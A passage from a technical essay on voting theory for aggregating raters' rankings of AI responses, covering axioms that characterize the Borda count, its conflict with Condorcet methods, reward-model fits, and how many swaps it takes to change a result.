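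The proof is shorter if a rater's judgments may contain cycles. Suppose a has at least as many wins as b in total. Because only margins matter, we can exchange individual judgments between raters, without changing any pairwise count, until a has at least as many wins as b for each rater. A rater's judgments may then no longer form a ranking, which is allowed here. Each rater alone now places a at least as high as b, and merging the raters preserves this.

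Nitzan and Rubinstein also show that reinforcement is needed to single out Borda. A rule that ranks responses by how many opponents each one beats or ties by majority, and uses Borda scores only to break ties, satisfies the other three conditions but not reinforcement. Developers who use majority-vote labels get something close to this rule.

Bubboloni and Gori extend Young's theorem to any table of wins and losses, including tables in which raters compared some pairs more often than others. Their theorem singles out the rule that scores each response by its wins minus its losses. With simpler labels, where raters give each response a thumbs up or a thumbs down, it singles out approval voting, which counts the thumbs up. If each rater names only a favourite, it singles out plurality. The plurality result doesn't contradict the earlier example, because naming only a favourite doesn't rank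 the rest, and every pair then ties only if all the responses have equally many votes.

Raters who face a long slate may rank only their top few responses. The developer must then decide how many points to give the rest. Terzopoulou and Endriss compare three options. If a rater names only a first choice on a slate of four, each of the other three responses could get 0 points, 2 points or the average, which is 1. Young's original cancellation condition selects the average, which also keeps the rater's total at the usual 6 points.

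### The conflict with Condorcet

Any rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner and treats all raters equally and all responses equally violates reinforcement with the same eleven raters as Copeland. It must choose A in the group of five and declare a complete tie in the group of six, so reinforcement requires it to choose A in the merged group. But the rule must choose B there because B is the merged group's Condorcet winner. The Borda count avoids the conflict by choosing B in the group of five, even though A is the Condorcet winner, and again in the merged group, where B has 13 points to A's 12.

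Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, kept versions of both principles by letting the rule choose whole rankings instead of winners. Adding neutrality and the Pareto property (respect for unanimous preferences) leads to Kemeny's rule, which chooses the rankings that disagree least with the raters' pairwise judgments. In the example, it chooses A, B, C for the group of five. For the group of six, three rankings tie: B, A, C; A, C, B; and C, B, A. No ranking is chosen for both groups, so reinforcement for rankings doesn't restrict the merged group's result, even though A comes first in a chosen ranking for each group.

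Reinforcement for rankings therefore restricts the choice of winner much less than reinforcement for sets of winners does. Lederer (2024) notes in *Bivariate Scoring Rules* that scoring rules and Kemeny's rule both satisfy reinforcement for rankings, but only scoring rules still satisfy reinforcement when the result is a set of winners. In one of his examples, three raters rank the responses a, b, c, d; two rank them b, c, d, a; and two rank them c, d, a, b. The top three responses are c, b, a in that order under Borda and a, b, c under Kemeny's rule.

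Another way to handle the conflict is to apply the Borda count repeatedly. The Baldwin rule removes the response with the lowest Borda score, recomputes the scores without it, and repeats until only the winner (or a tie) is left. The Nanson rule removes every response at or below the average score in each round. Both always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one, because it has an above-average score on every slate that includes it. Goto and Nakada (2026) prove in *Recursive Borda Aggregation* that no rule in this family satisfies reinforcement for complete rankings.

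Their proof uses a group whose margins form a pure cycle. With all three responses present, the cycle adds nothing to any score, so it doesn't affect which response is eliminated first. Eliminating that response breaks the cycle and leaves the group with a majority for one of the two remaining responses. The same thing happens with the eleven raters. C is eliminated first both in the group of five and in the merger, but A then beats B in the group of five and loses to B in the merger.

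Goto and Nakada therefore require agreement between groups to survive a merger only for the responses eliminated in the current round. They also require the rule to start afresh on the remaining responses. Together with neutrality, cancellation and a weak form of faithfulness, these conditions yield a family of repeated Borda rules, all of which choose the Condorcet winner. This result is attractive because it is reached without assuming Condorcet's standard.

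*Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule*, by the same pair, gives a more elementary proof for the Baldwin rule, but its cancellation axiom is stronger. The axiom requires all responses to tie whenever their Borda scores are equal, so the proof assumes the step about cycles that Young had to prove.

### Is reinforcement reasonable for batches of ratings?

Developers often collect ratings in batches, perhaps from different contractors or countries. If every batch favours the same response, it would be awkward for the pooled data to favour another, and reinforcement rules this out. Skowron and colleagues argue that rejecting reinforcement is hard to justify because it would mean treating large and small societies differently. This seems too strong, because the Copeland rule violates reinforcement even though copying every rater ten times never changes its result.

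A better test is a case in which two batches clearly have the same winner but the pool has a different one. Suppose a developer uses the Baldwin rule. In one batch, 30 raters rank A, B, C and 20 rank B, C, A. The rule removes C, and A beats B by 30 to 20. In another batch, 21 raters rank A, C, B; 20 rank B, A, C; and 20 rank C, B, A. The Borda scores are 62 for A, 60 for B and 61 for C, so the rule removes B, and A wins again, beating C by 41 to 20. In the pool of 111 raters, the rule removes C, and B beats A by 60 to 51.

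This fault is less serious than it looks. The second batch chose A after eliminating B by a single point, even though two thirds of its raters preferred B to A. Its choice was therefore poor evidence of how its raters compared the two, and the pooled data corrected it. Someone who thinks that majorities should decide can reasonably prefer the pooled result.

Reinforcement therefore matters most when only the winners of separate batches are visible, for instance when contractors report their conclusions but keep their labels private. An auditor who finds the same Borda winner in every batch knows that it wins overall. With the Baldwin or Copeland rule, the auditor would also need the pairwise counts. If the developer has all the labels in one place, reinforcement is more a matter of principle, and it gives a supporter of Condorcet little reason to switch to Borda.

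Reward models can also break reinforcement, because the Bradley–Terry fit follows the Borda order only when the pairs are suitably balanced. Suppose raters compare X with Z and Y with Z, but never X with Y. In one batch, X wins 9 of its 10 comparisons and Y wins 80 of 100. In a second batch, whose raters like Z more, X wins 60 of 100 and Y wins 5 of 10. A model fitted to either batch scores X highest. In the pooled data, X wins 69 of 110 comparisons and Y wins 85 of 110, so the pooled model scores Y highest. X looks worse only because most of its comparisons came from the raters who like Z more. A developer can prevent this by having each batch cover all pairs equally often, since the fitted order then matches Borda's in every batch and in the pool.

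## What singles out Borda when the set of raters is fixed?

When the set of raters is fixed, two conditions come closest to singling out the Borda count. The first, balancedness, requires that opposite swaps by two raters cancel. On almost every panel, Borda is the only scoring rule that satisfies it. The second is a weakened form of Kenneth Arrow's independence condition. With four or more responses, Borda is the only rule of any kind that satisfies this condition, treats all raters alike and all responses alike, and respects unanimous preferences.

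Young's theorem doesn't help here, because its reinforcement axiom compares the results of two groups with the result of their merger. A rule defined only for the same five raters has no results for smaller groups to compare. Faithfulness doesn't apply either, because it concerns a single rater. The Copeland rule satisfies the two remaining axioms, neutrality and cancellation, so they don't single out Borda. Heckelman and Ragan (2021), in *Symmetric Scoring Rules and a New Characterization of the Borda Count*, remark that people often overlook this limit of the theorem.

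### Opposite swaps

Kelly and Qi (2018), in *Balancedness of Social Choice Correspondences*, proposed balancedness, a condition that involves only one group of raters. Suppose one rater places response x directly above response y and another places y directly above x. Balancedness requires that if both raters swap x and y, the chosen set stays the same. The pair can be anywhere in each ranking, so a swap in one rater's top two places offsets the opposite swap in another's bottom two.

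An adjacent swap of x and y changes only the pairwise counts N(x, y) and N(y, x). One rater's swap lowers N(x, y) by one and the other's raises it by one, so together they leave all the counts unchanged. Every rule that depends only on pairwise counts is therefore balanced, including the Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and Baldwin rules. Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons is also balanced, because the swaps leave the pooled data, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Balancedness is compatible with the Condorcet criterion.

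Kelly and Qi list "maximin" among the rules that fail the condition, but they don't define it. In voting theory the name usually refers to the rule that chooses the response whose smallest pairwise count is largest. That rule is balanced because it depends only on pairwise counts, so they presumably mean the rule that chooses the response whose worst rank is best. If one rater ranks x, y, z and another ranks z, y, x, this second rule chooses y, which nobody puts last. After both raters swap x and y, it chooses x, so it isn't balanced.

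Balancedness also rules out ignoring a rater. If a rule ignored one rater, that rater could make the opposite of anyone else's swap without affecting the result. Balancedness requires the two swaps together to leave the result unchanged, so the other rater's swap couldn't affect it either. The rule would then choose the same responses however the raters ranked them.

A similar argument applies to rules that use only first places. One rater's favourite can change from a to c while another rater makes the opposite swap further down their ranking, where it has no effect. Kelly and Qi prove that with at least three raters and three responses, a balanced rule of this kind must give the same result on every profile without a unanimous favourite. So if a developer asks ten raters only for the best response, no balanced rule can distinguish nine votes to one from one vote to nine.

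### Why the steps must be equal

Four raters and three responses are enough to show how balancedness requires the same point gap between consecutive places. Let first place be worth 1 point, second place s points and last place 0.

| | Raters 1 and 2 | Raters 3 and 4 | Score of x | Score of y | Score of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | x, y, z | z, y, x | 2 | 4s | 2 |
| After | y, x, z | z, x, y | 4s | 2 | 2 |

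Raters 1 and 3 swap x and y in opposite directions, and so do raters 2 and 4. Balancedness means the rule chooses the same set before and after these swaps. Before the swaps, x and z have equal scores, so the rule chooses both or neither. After the swaps, y and z have equal scores, so the rule also chooses both or neither of them. The rule therefore chooses all three responses or none, and since it must choose at least one, it chooses all three. Their scores must then be equal, so 4s = 2 and second place is worth half of first place, as in the Borda count.

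The same profile shows that a Plackett–Luce fit to whole rankings is not balanced. It scores y about 0.35 above x and z before the swaps, and x about 0.35 above y and z after them. A Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score both times.

The argument extends to larger slates for any even number of raters. Let half the raters submit one ranking and the other half its reverse. Neighbours in the ranking are also neighbours in the reverse, so paired swaps can turn the ranking into any other without changing the chosen set. Any response can therefore reach any place, so all of them must tie. A first place plus a last place must then score the same as a second place plus a second-to-last place, so the score gap between the top two places equals the gap between the bottom two.

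To deal with the steps in between, put one response last in every ranking. It can't win, so the other places amount to a balanced scoring rule on a slate with one response fewer. If the steps on the smaller slate are equal, the only new step is the bottom one, and that equals the top one. Starting from three responses, this gives equal steps on a slate of any size. (The argument also covers panels of two raters, which Kelly and Qi's theorems on scoring rules leave out.)

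Panels with an odd number of raters need different profiles. For five raters, Kelly and Qi use the rankings x, y, z; z, y, x; y, x, z; x, z, y; and z, y, x. Here x and z score 2 + s each and y scores 1 + 3s. If the first two raters swap x and y, then y and z score 2 + s each and x scores 1 + 3s. As before, all three must tie, so s is one half. For bigger panels, they add raters in groups of three with the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. Each group gives every response the same number of points.

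### Three raters

With three raters and three responses, a rule can satisfy balancedness without being Borda. Kelly and Qi define Borda by giving the ranks weights of 1, 2 and 3 and choosing the response with the lowest total. Their counterexample changes the weights to 1, 2 and 3.1. The two rules differ when two raters rank x, y, z and one ranks y, z, x. Under Borda, x and y tie, but with the new weights x has 5.1 and y has 5, so y wins alone.

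This rule is still balanced. If both raters make their swaps at the same places, no total changes. Otherwise one of them ranks x, y, z and the other z, y, x (or the same with the names exchanged). Those two rankings nearly cancel, so the third rater's first choice wins before and after the swaps.

The exception extends beyond the number 3.1, which corresponds to a second-place value of about 0.52 on a scale where first place is worth 1 and last place 0. The same reasoning works for any second-place value strictly between 0 and two thirds, so on such a panel balancedness excludes plurality voting but allows a rule that values second place at a tenth of first.

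A fourth response removes the exception. Let the weights be 1, 2, p and q, with low totals again winning. (Balancedness rules out equal weights for the top two ranks, so we can set them to 1 and 2.)

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Total of a | Total of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a, y, x, b | b, a, x, y | x, y, b, a | 3 + q | 1 + 2p |
| Raters 1 and 2 swap x and y | a, x, y, b | b, a, y, x | x, y, b, a | 3 + q | 3 + q |
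| Raters 2 and 3 swap x and y | a, x, y, b | b, a, x, y | y, x, b, a | 3 + q | 4 + p |

At the start, y has a worse total than a, and b's total is no better than x's, so the rule chooses a, x or both. In the second profile, a and x tie, so the rule chooses both or neither. Since the chosen set never changes, it always contains both, and their totals must be equal in every row. The weights are therefore Borda's, because 1 + 2p = 4 + p gives p = 3, and 3 + q = 4 + p then gives q = 4. Kelly and Qi extend the result to longer slates by inserting more responses into these rankings.

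### How much balancedness proves

The theorem assumes that the rule is a scoring rule. When the set of raters could vary, reinforcement was the main justification for that assumption. A fixed panel needs a different justification, and Kelly and Qi refer to conditions for scoring rules that Peter Fishburn published in 1973. Without such conditions, balancedness doesn't single out Borda, because the Copeland and Kemeny rules satisfy it too. Heckelman and Ragan's result has a similar limitation. They give a set of properties that only Borda satisfies when both the raters and the responses can vary, but with a fixed number of raters they show only that no other scoring rule satisfies them.

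It's also debatable whether a swap at the top should exactly offset a swap in the middle. If each rater's valuations of four responses are independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected gap is 0.73 standard deviations between the top two and 0.59 between the middle two, so a swap at the top would on average reflect a larger change of mind. The difference is modest and depends on a distribution nobody has measured, so equal treatment is a sensible default. But a developer who knows that raters think hard about first place and rush the rest has a reason to depart from it.

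Mihara (2017), in *Characterizing the Borda ranking rule for a fixed population*, doesn't assume a scoring rule. The theorem concerns rules that rank all the responses and uses three conditions: a weakened form of neutrality, positive responsiveness (moving a response up helps it), and a stronger kind of cancellation. Under this last condition, changes in the relative positions of two responses that cancel each other leave the order of those two unchanged. (N. Sato's *A simple characterization of Borda rule for fixed electorate*, which Mihara cites, dates from the same year.)

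If x is three places above y in one ranking and one place below it in another, the gaps are +3 and −1. The sum of these gaps over all raters is x's Borda score minus y's. When changes that cancel have no effect, the comparison between x and y can depend only on this sum. Equal treatment of the two responses makes a sum of zero a tie, and positive responsiveness puts x ahead when the sum is positive.

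This kind of cancellation is much harder for a supporter of Condorcet to accept than balancedness. Suppose three raters rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A. One of the three then moves B above A, so A loses two places relative to B. The two who ranked B, C, A move A above C, so A gains one place from each. The changes cancel, and B leads A by one Borda point before and after. But the three-to-two majority for A over B has become a three-to-two majority for B over A. The Copeland rule reverses their order, as any rule that always ranks a Condorcet winner first must. Someone who thinks that majorities should decide will say that two raters' changes of mind about A and C can't make up for a third rater's change of mind about A and B.

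### Counting the responses in between

Arrow's independence condition of 1951 requires the order of two responses in the result to depend only on how each rater orders those two. Arrow proved that with three or more responses, the only rules that satisfy this condition for all possible rankings and respect unanimous preferences are those in which one rater dictates the result. Maskin weakens the condition by letting the order of two responses also depend on which other responses each rater places between them.

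The weaker condition still excludes plurality voting. In Maskin's example, based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality. If the 25% switch to Kasich, Trump, Rubio, Kasich wins with 60% of first places. A change in the order of Kasich and Trump would be unobjectionable, because some voters now rank them in a different order.

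That explanation is wrong. The 25% always ranked Kasich directly above Trump and only moved Rubio from first place to last. No voter ever ranked Rubio between Kasich and Trump, so Maskin's condition requires those two to stay in the same order in the result. Plurality changes their order, which violates the condition.

The Copeland rule also fails. If six raters rank X, Y, Z and four rank Y, Z, X, Copeland puts X first. If three of the six then move Z from last place to first, each response wins one majority contest and all three tie, although no rater has changed whether Z ranks between X and Y.

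Maskin's theorem combines the condition with anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness, which here includes breaking a tie in favour of a response that moves up. A special case shows where Borda's numbers come from. Suppose raters use only the rankings X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. If a third of the raters use each ranking, neutrality and anonymity require a complete tie. The first and last rankings both place X directly above Y, so they are interchangeable when determining the order of X and Y. X and Y must therefore tie whenever two thirds of the raters place X directly above Y. By positive responsiveness, X leads above two thirds and trails below. Borda has the same threshold, since each rater who places X directly above Y gives X a lead of one point and each of the others gives Y a lead of two.

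Maskin assumes infinitely many raters, so that exact fractions such as a third are always available. For unrestricted rankings, his proof in the 2020 draft also assumes that a polynomial describes the boundary between profiles where X leads and profiles where Y leads. He conjectured that the theorem holds without this assumption.

For three responses, it does not. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules far from Borda's that satisfy the conditions, with a slightly weaker form of positive responsiveness, both for infinitely many raters and for large enough finite panels. A simple rule shows how this is possible, even with Maskin's stricter form. Let p₁ and p₂ be the numbers of raters who place X one and two places above Y, and let q₁ and q₂ be the numbers who place Y one and two places above X. With n raters, define X's lead over Y as

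n · (Borda score of X − Borda score of Y) + p₁p₂ − q₁q₂,

and rank X above Y if the lead is positive. The extra terms for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X always add up to zero, just as the Borda differences do, so the leads never form a cycle. The factor n ensures that a response which moves up always gains more from its Borda score than it can lose through the extra term.

Suppose 4 raters rank X, Z, Y; 7 rank X, Y, Z; and 16 rank Y, X, Z. Y beats X by 39 Borda points to 38, and 16 of the 27 raters prefer Y to X. But the extra term is 7 × 4 = 28, so X's lead is −27 + 28 = 1, and X wins. It's hard to think of a reason to use this rule, but the conditions don't exclude it.

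In *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, Gendler (2025) proves that with four or more responses and any finite number of raters, only the Borda count, its reverse and the rule that always declares a tie satisfy anonymity, neutrality and the weakened independence condition. Of these, only Borda respects unanimous preferences. With infinitely many raters, the theorem also requires measurability, a technical condition that respect for unanimous preferences already guarantees.

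The proof repeatedly builds profiles in which several comparisons have the same gaps. Suppose three raters rank x, w, z, y; z, w, y, x; and y, w, x, z. The gaps between x and y are +3, −1 and −2. Comparing y with z and z with x gives the same three gaps in a different order, so all three comparisons must have the same outcome. A win or a loss would create a cycle among x, y and z, so all three are ties. Gendler chains such comparisons together to show that every tie in Borda scores must be a tie in the result. For instance, with five raters and gaps of +2, +1, −1, −1 and −1, the rule with the extra term puts X ahead, but a chain of twelve comparisons on a slate of four forces a tie.

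This is the strongest fixed-panel result for a developer whose raters rank four or more responses. It covers small panels and doesn't assume that responses earn points for their rank. Its case for Borda depends on the weakened independence condition, which a supporter of Condorcet has no more reason to accept than Mihara's cancellation condition.

### What small panels can't distinguish

The plurality winner in Borda's example of 21 electors is a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses a majority vote against each of the others. The Borda count never chooses a Condorcet loser, because such a candidate's Borda score is always below average. Fishburn and William Gehrlein showed in 1976 that every other scoring rule sometimes chooses one.

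*The Borda rule and the pairwise-majority-loser revisited* (Okamoto and Sakai, 2019) shows that this uniqueness fails for any fixed number of raters. With three responses and six raters, every scoring rule avoids the loser. A short calculation confirms this, apart from ties. The loser can beat each rival in at most two of the six rankings. At best it has two first places and four last places, for 2 points, or four second places and two last places, for 4s points. The average score is 2 + 2s, so the loser never wins outright and can share first place only if s is 0 or 1.

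With one more rater, plurality can choose a loser, meaning an alternative that a majority ranks below each of the others. If three raters put x first, two rank y, z, x and two rank z, y, x, then plurality chooses x, although four of the seven prefer y to x and the same four prefer z to x. Okamoto and Sakai prove that every scoring rule except Borda's chooses the loser in some profile once the panel is large enough. The size needed depends on how close the rule is to Borda's. Suppose first place scores 1, second place s and last place 0, with s slightly below 1/2. The loser then does best by collecting first places, of which it can have at most (n − 1)/2. To win, it needs at least the average score of n(1 + s)/3, so n must be at least 3/(1 − 2s). A rule with s = 0.49 therefore can't choose the loser with fewer than 150 raters.

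On a panel as small as four raters ranking three responses, a rule with s = 0.51 ranks any two responses as Borda does unless their Borda scores are equal. The four-rater proof excludes this rule only because it breaks a Borda tie in favour of y before the swaps and in favour of x after them. This is inconsistent, but a developer would rarely notice it.

A recent theorem appears to separate Borda from the other scoring rules much more sharply. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, say that one scoring rule dominates another if it chooses a Condorcet loser only in profiles where the other does, but not in all of them. Borda dominates every other scoring rule, and they prove that none of the others dominates any scoring rule. Even a rule close to Borda can choose a Condorcet loser where a rule much further from it does not. Suppose six raters rank y, x,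 z; six rank z, x, y; and one ranks y, z, x. If first place is worth 1 point, second 0.6 and last 0, x wins with 7.2 points to y's 7 and z's 6.6. But x is the Condorcet loser, because seven of the thirteen raters prefer y to x and seven prefer z to x. Plurality, which is much further from Borda, chooses y.

Closeness to Borda does help on average. Doi and Nakamura cite calculations for 101 voters and three candidates, in which plurality chooses an existing Condorcet loser with probability 4.7%, compared with only 0.1% for a rule that values second place at 0.4. Their own theorem compares rules on every possible profile and lets the number of raters vary, so its proof can use whatever panel size makes a rule fail. With six raters and three responses, all scoring rules with s strictly between 0 and 1 avoid the Condorcet loser on every profile, so none of them dominates another.

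## How many swaps does it take to change a Borda result?

In Example 1, where three raters rank A, B, C, D and two rank B, C, D, A, replacing B as the Borda winner takes three adjacent swaps. In other profiles of the same size, one swap changes the winner. The number of swaps depends on the size of the winner's lead and on how far below the winner each rater places the challenger.

### What one swap does

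An adjacent swap moves one Borda point from one response to the other, so swapping x and y changes the gap between their scores by 2. Swapping x with an adjacent third response changes the gap by 1, because y keeps its points. Swapping two other responses does not change the gap. These effects are the same anywhere in the ranking, so opposite swaps by two raters cancel and the Borda count is balanced.

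Under other scoring rules, the effect of a swap depends on where in the ranking it happens. If place k is worth s(k) points, exchanging x and y between places k and k + 1 changes their gap by 2(s(k) − s(k + 1)). Swapping either with a third response between those places changes the gap by half as much. Under plurality, exchanging x and y between the top two places changes the gap by 2, and swaps lower down have no effect.

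### Finding the swap margin

The swap margin is the smallest number of adjacent swaps that changes the winner. To find it for the Borda count, take one challenger at a time. Suppose the winner leads this challenger by g points. Only swaps that move the winner down or the challenger up reduce the lead. Each of them reduces it by 1, or by 2 if it takes the challenger past the winner. The challenger therefore comes out ahead once

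number of swaps + number of raters in whose rankings the challenger passes the winner > g.

If a rater places the challenger d places below the winner, moving the challenger just above the winner takes d swaps and cuts the winner's lead by d + 1 points. Each such move cuts the lead by one point more than the number of swaps it takes, so the method that uses the fewest swaps starts with the raters who place the two closest together and continues to those who place them further apart until the lead is gone. The swap margin is the smallest number of swaps this method gives for any challenger.

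In Example 1, B has 12 points, A 9, C 7 and D 2.

| Challenger to B | Lead to overturn | Swaps per pass, cheapest first | Swaps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 |

A wins if one of the two raters who put it last moves it up three places to first. That rater's ranking becomes A, B, C, D, and A beats B by 12 points to 11. C wins if any three raters swap B and C, which are adjacent in all five rankings. C then has 10 points, and A and B have 9 each. Two swaps are not enough for either A or C to win.

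These two routes correspond to different mistakes. Three raters who each confuse B with C have made three ordinary slips, while a rater who moves A from last to first has more likely changed their mind or misread the scale. If a rater means to enter B, C, D, A but enters it in reverse order, that one mistake amounts to six swaps and makes A the winner by 12 points to 9. So a swap margin of three doesn't protect the result against a single reversed ranking.

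Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind (2013) introduced the swap margin under the name "robustness radius" in *On Elections with Robust Winners*. They consider swaps a suitable unit when voters misjudge similar candidates or make small errors in filling out a ballot. When a recording device is faulty, they prefer to count the ballots that change, however much each one changes. By that count, the margin in Example 1 is one rater.

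They also treat a tie as a change of result, so a challenger only has to match the winner's score. This makes no difference in Example 1, where two swaps don't produce a tie, but it can lower the margin by one in other cases.

### The runner-up may not be the closest challenger

A swap that moves a response directly past the leader narrows the lead by two points instead of one, so overturning a lead of g points takes more than g/2 swaps and at most g + 1. The exact number depends on the rankings, and a third-place response can take fewer swaps to move into first than the runner-up.

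If we add two raters of each kind to Example 1, five rank A, B, C, D and four rank B, C, D, A. B now has 22 points, A 15 and C 13. The runner-up, A, needs six swaps to overtake B, because it must climb three places to pass B in any ranking where B is ahead. C is two points further behind but needs only five swaps, because it is next to B in every ranking and each swap with B closes the gap by two points. Computing the margin from the runner-up alone would therefore overstate it, giving six swaps instead of five.

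Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Winners*, found something similar in simulated elections, where the winner's lead over the runner-up could be a poor guide to how well the winner withstood random swaps. Still, a very large lead is always safe against a few swaps. For example, it takes at least 51 swaps to overturn a lead of 100 points.

### Do equal steps make Borda winners safer?

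Scoring rules can be compared fairly if each is rescaled to give first place 1 point and last place 0. The m − 1 steps between places then add up to 1, so the largest step is at least 1/(m − 1), and it equals 1/(m − 1) only if all the steps are equal, as they are under Borda. The Borda count is therefore the only scoring rule that minimizes the largest possible effect of a single swap. With four items, one swap changes the score gap between two items by at most 2/3 under Borda, compared with 2 under plurality.

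The points for each place also determine the winner's lead, and a rule with smaller steps may produce a much smaller lead, as in Example 2. Borda winners are therefore not necessarily harder to unseat.

| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C, D |
| 1 | B, C, D, A |

The Borda scores are 12 for A, 11 for B, 6 for C and 1 for D. If one of the four raters who rank A first and B second swaps them, B wins by 12 points to 11, so the swap margin is one. Under plurality, A leads B by four first places to one, and the same swap leaves A ahead by three to two. The pairwise majority for A over B changes in the same way, so overturning either result takes two swaps.

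On the common scale, A leads by 1/3 under Borda and by 3 under plurality. The largest effect of a swap is three times smaller under Borda, but the lead is nine times smaller. The four raters who favour A each put B directly below it, which gives A a lead of four ordinary Borda points. The dissenting rater puts A three places below B, which reduces that lead to one point. Someone who cares about strong objections will think the small margin accurately reflects a real weakness in A's position, while someone who cares about majorities will think A is a clear winner, even though one mistaken swap can make it lose.

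Example 1 shows the opposite, since changing the result takes three swaps under Borda and one under either plurality or pairwise majority. Both contrasts remain when every rater is copied 100 times, so neither is due to the small number of raters.

| Rule | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 1, copied 100 times | Example 2, copied 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 3 | 1 | 226 | 51 |
| Plurality | 1 | 2 | 51 | 151 |
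| Pairwise majority | 1 | 2 | 51 | 151 |

The margins in Example 1 are hard to compare because the rules choose different winners. Borda's margin of three measures how secure B is, while the other two measure how secure A is. In a cleaner example, one rater ranks the responses A, B, C, D, two rank them A, C, D, B, and two rank them B, A, C, D. All three rules choose A. If the first rater swaps A and B, B becomes both the plurality winner and the Condorcet winner. Under Borda, A starts with 13 points to B's 8 and C's 7, and it takes four swaps to put another response ahead. So even when the rules agree on the winner, either kind of rule can be the more fragile one.

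Equal steps also don't reduce the average step, which is 1/(m − 1) for every scoring rule on the common scale. Plurality puts the entire drop in score between first and second place, while Borda spreads it evenly across the ranking. Spreading it helps if raters mostly confuse their first and second choices. If they choose the best response carefully and rush the rest, their errors change the Borda scores but not the plurality scores.

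### How secure can a winner be?

Shiryaev and colleagues also asked how large the swap margin can get when the profile favours the winner as much as possible. They start with an upper limit that applies to any rule under which a response wins when every rater ranks it first. Under such a rule, moving any challenger to the top of every ranking unseats the winner. In a single ranking, the swaps needed to move each challenger to the top separately add up to at most 1 + 2 + … + (m − 1), or m(m − 1)/2. For n raters the total is at most nm(m − 1)/2, so at least one of the m − 1 challengers needs no more than nm/2 swaps.

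The Borda count comes close to this limit. The proof uses a profile in which every rater puts the same response first, while half rank the others in one order and half in the reverse order. The challengers all have middling scores, far below the winner's. With ten raters and ten responses, the winner has 90 points and each challenger has 40. The challenger that needs the fewest swaps to draw level needs 41, against a limit of 50. Under plurality, the largest possible margin with the same numbers of raters and responses is only 8.

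In half-approval, each rater gives one point to every response in the top half of their ranking.

| Rule | Largest possible swap margin, approximately |
|---|---|
| Borda | nm/2 |
| Pairwise majority | between 0.167nm and 0.183nm |
| Half-approval | nm/8 |
| Plurality | n |

The result for the pairwise majority is a range because the upper and lower bounds don't quite meet. It applies to every rule that always chooses a Condorcet winner. These rules are much less robust than Borda on the profile where Borda does so well. One challenger is directly below the winner in half of the rankings, so with ten raters, five swaps turn a unanimous preference for the winner over that challenger into a tie.

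These figures are less useful for judging Borda in practice than they appear in the table. They come from profiles in which every rater agrees on the best response, so all the rules choose it and a developer hardly needs an aggregation rule. When raters disagree about first place, as in Example 2, a Borda winner can still lose after one swap. The bounds are also for the case where someone picks the most damaging swaps. Shiryaev and colleagues note that Procaccia and others had earlier found plurality robust and Borda fragile, using random swaps and each rule's least robust profiles.

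The Borda winner is also the response that needs the fewest swaps to reach the top of every ranking. A response in place k needs k − 1 swaps to reach first place, so its total over all n raters is n(m − 1) minus its Borda score. *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking* (2026) credits this result to Farkas and Nitzan in 1979. In Example 1 the totals are 3 swaps for B, 6 for A, 8 for C and 13 for D, which is a good reason to choose B if the winner should be as close as possible to unanimous support. But a response that is close to unanimous support can still be easy to defeat. In Example 2, A needs only three swaps to become everyone's first choice, as B does in Example 1, yet it loses after one swap.

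### Computing margins for other rules and other costs

For most scoring rules, the passes that need the fewest swaps are not always the best ones, because a swap near the top may change the scores more than a swap near the bottom. For each rater and each possible number of swaps, Shiryaev and colleagues try every way of dividing the swaps between moving the winner down and moving the challenger up, and keep the division that reduces the lead most. They then find the best way to divide a given total number of swaps among the raters. The running time grows only polynomially with the number of raters and responses, so a computer can find the margin quickly for any ordinary scoring rule.

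The method for Borda needs a small change to work for the pairwise majority. Passes still go in order from those that need the fewest swaps to those that need the most, but a swap that does not complete a pass does not affect the majority. The winner loses its status once some challenger has passed it in enough rankings to end its majority over that challenger.

All of this treats every swap as equally likely or gives every swap the same weight. Real raters confuse two good answers much more easily than a correct answer and a false one, so a developer might want to give some swaps more weight than others. With unequal weights, the problem becomes NP-hard for several rules, including Copeland's, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. Shiryaev and colleagues conjecture that it is also NP-hard for Borda but could not prove it. This would hardly matter for a slate of four and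 a few dozen raters, since each ranking has only 24 possible replacements and a computer can handle them all with the same step-by-step method.

It is also much harder to find the fewest swaps that make one particular response win. Boehmer and colleagues list this problem as NP-hard for Borda even when all swaps cost the same. A challenger can unseat the winner by overtaking that one response, but to win it has to overtake all the others, and a swap that lowers one rival may raise another. A developer checking whether errors could have changed the result only needs to find the fewest swaps that unseat the winner, which is easy. Someone who wants to promote a chosen response faces the hard problem in general, but this is weak protection, because the theorem concerns the worst cases and an attacker may find a good set of swaps without proving that it is the smallest.

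### Changes below first place

Training uses the scores of all the responses, so a developer may also care whether the rest of the order is stable. *Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (2026) shows that a list of Borda scores is a straight-line distance of Δ/√2 from the nearest change in order, where Δ is the smallest gap between any two scores. An adjacent swap raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1, which moves the list by √2, so producing a tie anywhere in the order takes at least Δ/2 swaps.

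In Example 1, A and C have the smallest gap, two points. The formula allows for a tie after one swap, but no rater places A and C next to each other, so one swap can't exchange them. Two swaps can reverse their order. If one of the first three raters moves C up to first place, the scores become 11 for B, 9 for C, 8 for A and 2 for D. Changing the winner takes one more swap than changing the order below B.

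A developer might also keep the best few responses to a prompt instead of only the winner. In *Robustness among multiwinner voting rules* (2021, first appeared in 2017), Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues asked how many members of a chosen set can change after a single adjacent swap. They found that for typical rules, one swap can change either at most one member or the whole set, depending on the rule.

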